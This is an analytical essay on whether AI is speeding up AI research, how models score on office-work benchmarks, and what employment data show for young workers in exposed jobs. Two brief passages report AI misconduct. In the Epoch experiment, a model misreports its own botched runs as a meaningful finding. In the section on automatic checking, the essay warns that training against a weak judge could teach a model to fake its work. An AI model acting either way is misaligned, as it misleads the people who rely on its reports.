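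AI may not be the cause of the speedup. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump in scores with Mythos Preview, considers whether Anthropic optimizes for its internal benchmarks and whether it had simply trained an unusually large model, in which case progress might slow again. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

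Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not reflect how fast AI is improving at messier work.

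If METR is right, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because labs train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and AI sped up only the search for algorithms, that search would have to go three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.

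The search for algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple model in which both matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labor. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labor. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, sustaining that pace takes even more labor, which Cotra roughly estimates at ten times the original amount.

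That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but the estimate depends on how well labor can replace computing power. Cotra's model sets the elasticity of substitution between the two at 1. If it were 0.5, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer for tasks across the whole economy, even unlimited labor could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress, and overall progress would less than double. So if METR is right about the speedup and its cause, a shortage of chips has so far held back research less than many economists would expect, though AI may instead have contributed less than METR thinks.

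### Whether AI can replace researchers

Anthropic's formal findings sound much more modest. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a document on their safety testing, Anthropic judged the models well below its human engineers at AI research and development. METR's testing was consistent with this. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers." On September 1, Anthropic again judged its newest model, Mythos 5.1, to be well below its researchers and engineers.

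These findings are consistent with METR's estimate, because AI can double the pace of research while people still do the parts it can't. In its May review, METR had already faulted Anthropic for overlooking that research might speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

Under Anthropic's current safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress once models improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the reason. In a public document in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from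 one of the document's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it had already met.

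A few days later, in the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again decided that its models had not crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards in detail, objected strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), pointing out that METR had just put the acceleration at about 1.9 and possibly as high as 3. METR's range of error is so wide that the difference between 1.9 and 2 is not meaningful, and Anthropic has a stake in whether the threshold is crossed. The speed at which the estimates have grown matters more for the order of events. Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 or more in late September, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

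Under the AI Futures Project's newer test, a company has an Automated Coder if it would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI. Anthropic may be close to meeting this test, since it would lose most of its code output if its engineers had to write everything by hand. But without engineers, nobody would review what Claude writes, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most complex inference work. Full automation is further off, because both companies still rely on people to decide what to work on.

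### Research taste

Anthropic has tested whether Claude can make some of these decisions. From early 2026 sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, Anthropic selected 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It gave each model only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, with access to how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

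Anthropic chose these 129 moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so 64 percent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models had the better suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. If those two rates held for all of a researcher's decisions, Claude would have the better suggestion more than half the time only if the researcher went wrong in over two-thirds of them. The improvement since November comes to only about 17 of the 129 moments. Choosing the next step in a debugging session is also much easier than deciding which line of research deserves six months of work and a large share of a company's chips.

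Anthropic thinks taste may be like other skills that AI once lacked and then acquired, such as explaining why a joke is funny. Like Clark, it also argues that most progress takes little inspiration, since ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models, come years apart. Even if Claude never develops good taste, each person could direct far more work than before, and research would keep speeding up.

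Research taste may still be harder for AI to learn than coding was, because feedback on research decisions is slow and scarce. Anthropic concedes that today's training methods might never produce the judgment of a great researcher, and that producing it could take a new idea on the scale of the Transformer. If so, people would have to come up with the most important missing idea.

Computing power affects how much a lack of taste in choosing experiments would hold AI back. Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 100 large experiments a year. If one in five of the experiments chosen by its best researchers led to an improvement, the lab would get 20 improvements a year. If an AI chose the experiments and only one in twenty led to an improvement, the lab would get 5, however many copies of the AI it ran. Testing ideas on small models first could narrow the gap by weeding out bad ones, but some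 ideas only work, or only fail, at full scale.

A lab in this position would keep a small group of people to choose the experiments and would automate nearly everything else. If choosing experiments were 5 percent of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research could go up to 20 times as fast with people still in charge of its direction. That could change the world almost as quickly as full automation would. The group might also be too small to do much if its members disagreed with where the research was going.

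The evidence so far only slightly favors Anthropic's view that taste will improve, because it comes from small decisions over a few months. A rise in the 20 percent figure would be more convincing than a further rise in the 64 percent figure, because it would mean Claude was beating researchers at moments when they knew what they were doing.

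## Whether AI does other office work as well

Tests that use real or realistic paid work suggest that AI has been improving at AI research and other office work together. It could take over research well before other office work if it were much better at research, but these tests don't suggest that it is. AI handles clearly defined tasks better than open-ended ones, but both kinds of work include plenty of each.

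### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can do a freelance project well enough for a paying client to accept the result. It covers 240 projects that freelancers had already completed on Upwork, such as redesigning an engagement ring or animating an advertisement for a tree-care company. On average, a project took 29 hours and cost the client about $600. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and it passes if human evaluators think its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

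When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent passed six projects, or 2.5 percent. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had passed 38, or 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of this improvement came from a better setup. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software, while Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticize its drafts. But Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 8.3 percent with the same setup and a smaller budget.

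Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If a client ran it on every project and kept only the acceptable results, each acceptable result could cost as much as $950, which is more than the freelancer charged. A client who knew in advance which projects suited the AI would pay far less.

AI does much better on *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test by OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their work in 44 occupations. The tasks include preparing a price quote for medical equipment and compiling an investigator's report on an insurance claim. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

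Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that the best model in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional 47.6 percent of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). The best score on the Remote Labor Index that month was 4 percent.

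The two tests give such different results because they cover different work. GDPval mostly asks for research and writing, and supplies all the information needed. The freelance projects mostly involve images, sound or 3D models, and require getting many small details right in software that AI agents use poorly. Whether AI matches professionals therefore depends heavily on the kind of office work.

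GDPval is no longer much use for tracking progress. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship model. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) calls GDPval badly outdated because OpenAI designed it before AI agents were in common use.

### The same models at software and at office work

A new model's gains over the previous one show more about whether AI is better at software or at office work than its scores on different tests do. Those scores show little because they depend on how hard each test's tasks are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* makes it possible to compare gains because it gives scores for both kinds of work.

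Three of its tests cover a wider range of computer work. *ShellBench* (2026) describes AutomationBench, which has 600 business workflows across 47 simulated apps. Its designers planted misleading records and company rules, and a program checks whether everything ends in the right state. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) draws on more than 250 industry experts and covers 55 fields of non-physical work. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an agent has to carry information between applications in long professional workflows, some of which use specialized software.

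| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 55 professional fields | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (partial credit) | Desktop software | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| FrontierCode Extended | Coding | 60.6% | 64.5% |

The gains range from 6 to 23 percentage points on office work and from 1 to 21 points on coding, so coding isn't clearly improving faster. Anthropic's models also improved on both between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, from 17.4 to 31.4 percent on AutomationBench and from 44.5 to 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench. However, OpenAI chose which test results to publish and trained GPT-6 Astra specifically for professional work.

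These scores also count against the idea that routine office jobs are about to disappear. GPT-6 Astra failed more than half of AutomationBench, which tests the sort of work that Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over before research. In June 2026, the agents tested on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam fully passed fewer than 1 percent of tasks on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 59.3 percent in the table.

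Coding is only part of AI research. Kan and colleagues' own test, GDPx, includes tasks in recursive self-improvement, finance, law and eight other fields. The best model scored 12 percent overall in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra was clearly the best at the self-improvement tasks, while nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Kan and colleagues set out to write tasks that the best models usually fail, and they may have written harder ones for finance and law, so the gap may overstate how much better AI is at AI research.

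Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, which includes both AI research and more ordinary office tasks. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

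The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave other models too little room to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Such lapses in judgment would be as much of a problem for automating research as for automating office work such as design.

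Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that these two newer models also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. Eleven tasks at one research institute are a small sample, but they suggest that poor judgment holds AI back in both research and office work. If so, a model with much better judgment would probably be better at both.

### A rising tide of text-based work

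The broadest evidence comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI suddenly becomes able to do particular kinds of work, like a crashing wave, or improves at nearly everything at once, like a rising tide. The researchers had 41 models respond to realistic examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the O*NET database. People with experience of each task then rated the responses from 1 to 9, where 7 meant the work was just good enough for a manager to accept without edits.

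Across all models, 60 percent of responses scored at least 7. About half were as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If this pace continues, AI would reach a success rate of 88 to 97 percent on most of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this projection as an upper bound because computing power may grow more slowly.

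Computing work had no lead:

| Occupations | Success rate | Average length of task |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Business and finance | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Computing tasks are longer than office support tasks. This could account for about five points of the eight-point difference in their success rates, based on the study's overall relationship between task length and success. Computing and business tasks have the same success rate.

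These results favor the view that AI's ability at AI research and at other office work will rise together. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most groups of occupations, which makes a long period when AI can do AI research but not other office work less plausible. The results also fit Christiano's expectation of gradual progress better than Yudkowsky's of a sudden break.

But the study is weak evidence about agents. The newest models it tested are from 2025, each prompt contained all the information needed, and answers were limited to 700 words. Mertens and colleagues couldn't test work that requires opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. Most of the progress that labs reported in 2026 was in agents that can do such work, so AI could have moved ahead in software work in ways the study would miss.

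### Why time horizons don't travel well

METR's time horizon works for software because longer tasks are much harder for AI. Based on the slope that Mertens and colleagues report for METR's data, making a task ten times longer would cut a 60 percent success rate to about 34 percent. In their own data on workplace tasks, the same increase in length would cut it only to about 53 percent.

Time horizons are hard to interpret outside software because a task's length has so little effect on how well AI does it. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of workplace task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, compared with the four months METR finds for software. But a model's success rate needs to rise by only about two percentage points for it to handle tasks twice as long equally well. The researchers prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose by 8 to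 10 percentage points a year for the best models.

On the Remote Labor Index, long projects are no harder for AI than short ones, and may be slightly easier. AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it can't reliably transcribe music or try out a video game, tasks that can be quick for a skilled person. A lab's AI might therefore complete coding work that would take a person two days and still fail at an hour's work from another job. For the same reason, a short time horizon on some kind of office work wouldn't show that AI is years behind at that work.

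### Coding agents outside software

People in other occupations have started using the agents that AI companies built for programmers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and inferred the user's occupation where it could. Managers, salespeople and lawyers were the fastest-growing groups of users outside software. A lawyer might have the agent write a program that checks a folder of contracts for missing clauses.

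In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs did almost as well as programmers. They achieved what they wanted, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 29 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for people in software jobs. Data analysis and writing grew from about 10 to 20 percent of all sessions, while fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent.

This is good evidence that skill at coding is useful in other jobs, because a program can do a lot of what an office worker does by hand. It is weaker evidence that AI could do those jobs alone, because users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80 percent of those about how to do it. Knowledge of the subject also mattered more than a background in programming. Novices in the subject had firmly successful sessions only 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for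 people with at least intermediate knowledge. The lawyers and managers who choose to use a coding agent are also probably more comfortable with computers than their colleagues.

### What could keep AI research ahead

The automatic checking that helps labs train AI to code can fail badly on other work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 percent, while human evaluators gave it 6.3 percent.

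In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce a realistic picture of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, which requires the same software skills that the agents lack. A lab that trained a model to satisfy a judge without those skills could teach it to fake its work.

Routine office work, such as data entry, is often easier to check than design or legal advice. AutomationBench uses a program to confirm that an agent left the right entries in the right records, and a lab could train on simulated offices of this kind. Being easy to check therefore gives coding less of an advantage over data entry than over design or legal advice.

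Labs can also buy the data they lack about other occupations. Kan and colleagues wrote their tasks with 14 specialized companies, and they say startups that build training environments have made the tests in individual fields much better. Labs will probably start with the occupations that promise the most revenue.

The unwritten knowledge that AI lacks includes which problems to look for. Surge AI, which sells training services to AI developers, tested AI on tax work in *DAYJOB* (2026). In one example, a woman asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through. A good accountant would probably have warned her without being asked.

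AI research involves unwritten knowledge too, but the people with that knowledge work at the companies building the agents. They can notice what an agent is missing and change its instructions or training the same week. An accountant can correct an agent's work, but usually can't retrain it.

Working with other people could protect many jobs for longer. Brand and Burnham point out that in GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test of banking, consulting and legal work, the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. Real clients change their minds, and colleagues disagree about what the client wants. Researchers deal with this too, but it is most of a manager's or salesperson's job.

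The clearest difference between AI research and other work is that many other jobs include physical tasks. In the MIT study, AI had its highest success rate, 69 percent, in installation, maintenance and repair, but only because the study left out the physical tasks. AI that writes a good repair estimate still can't replace the mechanic. The need for physical work protects tens of millions of workers, but not the office workers whose layoffs alone would amount to mass displacement.

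### What could let other work catch up

The agents that do best on the Remote Labor Index are coding agents. The Center for AI Safety ran Claude models in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gave them a tool for seeing the screen, clicking and typing. It did not have to build separate agents for design or architecture. So at least some of the skills that labs develop for programming, such as planning and recovering from errors, carry over to very different work.

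An agent that can operate any program also reduces the need to connect AI to each one separately. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 for its predecessor. If agents keep getting faster, AI could work with the outdated software in an insurance office without anyone replacing it first.

Skills don't carry over completely from one kind of work to another, though. On GDPx, Claude Opus 5.5 was best at chip design and trading, GPT-6 Astra at self-improvement and materials science, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at software engineering. If a single general ability explained the scores, the same model would lead in almost every field. Safety filters explain some of the differences, because they block certain models from answering biology and cybersecurity questions, but what each lab trained its models to do probably matters too.

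A lab that put most of its training into AI research could therefore make its AI clearly better at that research than at other office work. To keep that lead large for years, the lab would have to give up a lot of revenue from other work. A lead of some months seems much easier to sustain, and could be long enough if the last stages of automating AI research go quickly.

### From a test score to a job

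The 64 percent success rate on office tasks in the MIT study doesn't mean that AI could do 64 percent of office jobs, or even save 64 percent of the time. Suppose an assistant writes reports that take an hour each. AI gets 64 percent of them right, but the assistant has to spend 15 minutes checking each one and rewrite the bad ones from scratch. The average report then takes 36.6 minutes, which saves 39 percent of the time. If AI got 95 percent right, the average report would take 18 minutes, 15 of them spent on checking. The employer could save the remaining time only by using the AI's reports unchecked.

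Mertens similarly warns in Murray's *How will AI automation hit* that the study's success rates are not the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with near-perfect scores on current tests would change office jobs roughly the way coding agents have changed programming, with people doing less of the work themselves and more planning, delegating and checking.

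Employers can still start using AI for a task soon after it scores well on that task in a test. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, though its designers still make the harder graphics.

AI's effects might show up early in freelance work, because clients can stop hiring freelancers without laying anyone off. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, and that projects related to AI had larger budgets and took more hours. Some freelancers may be losing work that others are gaining. Testing whether AI can complete last year's projects wouldn't reveal that shift.

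## What employment data show so far

Employment records can show whether employers are replacing people with AI, which tests of AI can't, but only after some delay. Up to mid-2026, they showed a marked drop in hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI in the United States and France, but nothing close to mass displacement. Economists disagree about how much of that drop is due to AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

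Brynjolfsson and colleagues combine payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers, with scores for each occupation's exposure to AI. They follow full-time workers at a fixed set of these firms, so that ADP gaining or losing customers can't distort the results. The scores come from a 2024 study that used GPT-4 to rate how susceptible each task in the O*NET database is to automation by language models. An occupation's score combines the ratings of its tasks. The researchers sort occupations into fifths by score and compare how employment has changed in each fifth among workers of about the same age.

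Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. For every 100 young workers in the more exposed jobs in 2022, there were about 89 in 2026, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest.

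Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline of 13 percent in August 2025 and one of 16 percent that November. Both figures came from a statistical model that removed changes affecting a whole firm. The 19 percent figure uses a simpler measure, by which the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so comparing it with the 13 percent figure overstates how fast the gap grew.

Young workers haven't been leaving or losing exposed jobs more often. Since 2022, departures have fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay has hardly diverged between the two groups either, although the records leave out bonuses and stock, which matter a lot in many exposed jobs.

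Two other patterns suggest that AI contributed to the losses. Using Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users hand whole tasks over to Claude, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The losses were also largest in the states that use Claude most, where employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell about 19 percent. But those states probably also have many technology firms, which had other reasons to cut back.

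### How much of the gap AI explains

Exposed occupations differ from the rest in many ways besides exposure. More of their workers went to college and can work from home, for example. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences, using firms they could follow back to 2018:

| Adjusted for | Employment growth of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed fifth compared with least exposed |
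|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower |
| Remote work | 15 points lower |
| Share of college graduates | 9 points lower |
| All three | 8 points lower |

Adjusting for education makes the most difference. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so recent graduates may be less well prepared than earlier ones, and employers may be hiring fewer of them for that reason. If so, the adjusted figure is better. But AI is good at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. The 8 points that remain after all three adjustments could be due to chance.

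The end of the pandemic boom in office work is a less convincing explanation. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs had risen about 13 points relative to their employment in the least exposed jobs. It then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom by late 2022, and the decline has continued for more than three years since.

Some economists blame remote work for rising youth unemployment. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research finding that working from home weakens employers' incentives to hire young people, perhaps because beginners are harder to train remotely. A 2026 study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment shrank a lot once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis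 as closely as they could with the ADP data and found that AI exposure still predicted less hiring of young people. The two teams used different records, and neither result is conclusive.

National data raise a bigger doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths grew to 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in the government's American Community Survey, which could be due to chance. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than other jobs.

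Changes in how the government weights its survey explain some of the difference. Young people who would once have taken office jobs at large companies may also have found similar work at hospitals or schools outside the ADP sample. If so, much of the apparent loss is a shift between employers.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that their estimates adjusting for firm-wide changes have become more sensitive to the choice of method. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, since the gap kept growing after interest rates fell and is largest where AI does whole tasks. Half might be a reasonable guess, but the data don't rule out a much smaller share.

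### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, found a similar pattern in different data. The researchers used administrative records of people starting and leaving permanent jobs between January 2019 and March 2026. They had a language model rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact the work requires. The occupations rated most exposed to AI included translators, journalists and financial analysts.

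Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at about 75,000 hires a year. The gap between exposed and less exposed occupations was 20.8 points among people in their twenties and 3.8 points among older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

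However, young people were also leaving permanent jobs less often. Departures fell 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. A company that loses fewer people has fewer places to fill, so the drop in departures may explain much of the drop in hiring. Young people may also have stayed in their jobs because other companies were hiring less. Either way, a drop of 75,000 hires a year doesn't mean that the number of jobs fell by that much.

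The study also compared firms by how much AI they use, which is a more direct test than comparing occupations. According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms. However, firms that adopt AI early are often growing for other reasons, which could hide some job losses.

In Canada, the evidence for an effect is weaker. A Statistics Canada study found little sign that AI explained the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a generally weak job market. The Bank of Canada also sees few signs of a large effect, but its *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* reports hints that some people are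 finding it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations.

Timing is also a problem for studies that do find an effect. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released to the public on November 30 of that year, and few companies could have changed their hiring because of it before the year ended.

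### What executives and other economists report

Researchers can survey employers about AI's effect instead of inferring it from exposure scores. In *Firm Data on AI*, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), about eight in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms.

A French survey found similar results. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67 percent of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, and that 31 percent of those users had already seen productivity gains. That means only about 21 percent of all firms this size were using AI and had seen gains.

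Executives may miss some effects. A department head who leaves a junior analyst's job unfilled because AI can draft the reports might never tell the chief executive. Still, if AI had displaced millions of people, far more than a fifth of executives would have noticed an effect.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, also found no sign of widespread losses when it looked at whole occupations in 2025. This kind of evidence is good at ruling out mass displacement but poor at detecting what Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of their sample, so a large change in that group barely changes the total.

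In a March 2026 study, Anthropic's economists found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between workers exposed to AI and those insulated from it, according to Digital Applied (2026). They also found that the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds got jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by 14 percent, though this was only marginally significant.

These two findings are compatible because government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who wants to be a financial analyst but has never worked as one doesn't count as an unemployed analyst. If AI mainly keeps people from being hired in the first place, unemployment rates by occupation will show little of this effect.

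### The market for programmers

Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, and some of their work is also part of AI research. If AI were causing job losses, software would be an obvious place to look for them.

Software employment was already weak before AI could do much programming. According to ADP Research, the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. The Claude models of early 2024 could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes, which was too little to replace a developer. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. From 2022, American tax law also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it.

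AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline in programming jobs. France's statistics office, Insee (2026), reported in March that employment in computer programming had turned downward over the previous two years in both France and the United States, even though the value the industry produced was rising. The decline mostly affected new entrants. This pattern is consistent with AI letting companies get more done with fewer beginners, but also with companies gradually correcting for having hired too many people during the pandemic.

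Digital Applied cites Stanford figures showing employment of young software developers nearly 20 percent below its 2024 peak, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that employment of software engineers is still growing. Both claims could be true, because employment can fall among developers in their early twenties while it grows among older ones. Figures for the programming industry can also differ from figures for programmers, because they include the industry's salespeople and leave out programmers who work for banks or carmakers.

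Pay data don't suggest a collapse in demand for developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that after ChatGPT came out, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the difference had narrowed by mid-2026. This growth may not reflect raises, since average pay also rises when companies stop hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

Vacancies are harder to interpret than employment or pay. AI makes job advertisements very easy to write, and research by Emma Wiles and John Horton suggests that this leads employers to post more openings they don't really intend to fill. A recovery in advertised programming jobs would therefore be weak evidence of a recovery in hiring.

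The gap among young workers stays about the same size without computer occupations, so it isn't just a software slump. In customer service, too, employment has fallen among young workers but held steady or grown among older ones.

Job losses in software alone couldn't amount to mass displacement. If two million American programmers lost their jobs in the same month and none found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by just over one percentage point. Such losses would also be a late sign that AI was automating AI research, because an AI that could replace most programmers would probably already be doing most of the engineering at AI companies.

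### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Some companies have said they are cutting jobs because of AI, as Block did when it dismissed nearly half of its staff in February 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts in the United States, counted about 1.2 million in 2025. Employers cited AI for about 55,000 of them, which is less than 5 percent of the announced cuts and about 0.03 percent of the labor force.

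Such counts can be too high because a chief executive sounds more forward-looking when blaming job cuts on AI than when admitting to hiring too many people or losing customers. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) finds in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that the first redundancies attributable to AI have been mainly in finance and information technology, but that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. Announcements also include cuts expected over several years, some of which may never happen.

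The counts can be too low for at least as many reasons. They leave out jobs that employers don't refill, which the American and French data suggest is AI's main effect so far. They also leave out freelancers and the staff of outside suppliers. If a bank replaces a contractor's call center with AI, the contractor announces the layoffs and gives the loss of a client as the reason. Likewise, a translation agency whose customers have switched to AI will attribute its layoffs to falling sales. Some employers would also rather not mention AI, for fear of upsetting their remaining staff.

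Records of unemployment insurance claims don't depend on what employers say. A 2026 study of claims in California, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found suggestive evidence that college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI were being laid off at higher rates. This is one of the few signs that AI may be causing people to lose jobs they already have. But the study covers only California, which has an unusually large number of technology companies.

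### The distance from mass displacement

The American unemployment rate rose from about 3.6 percent when ChatGPT came out to about 4.4 percent in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even if AI had caused the whole increase, which is very unlikely, its effect would have been less than one percentage point in three years. In Canada, unemployment fell slightly in June 2026 and youth employment rebounded, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Canada's job market holds steady in June* (2026).

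By a rough calculation, the gap among young Americans amounts to at most about 1 percent of the labor force. Private employers have about 135 million workers, and if a tenth of them are 22 to 25, that is 13.5 million people. In November 2022, about 57 percent of workers that age in the ADP sample were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, which would be about 7.7 million people nationwide. A 19 percent gap would then be about 1.5 million jobs.

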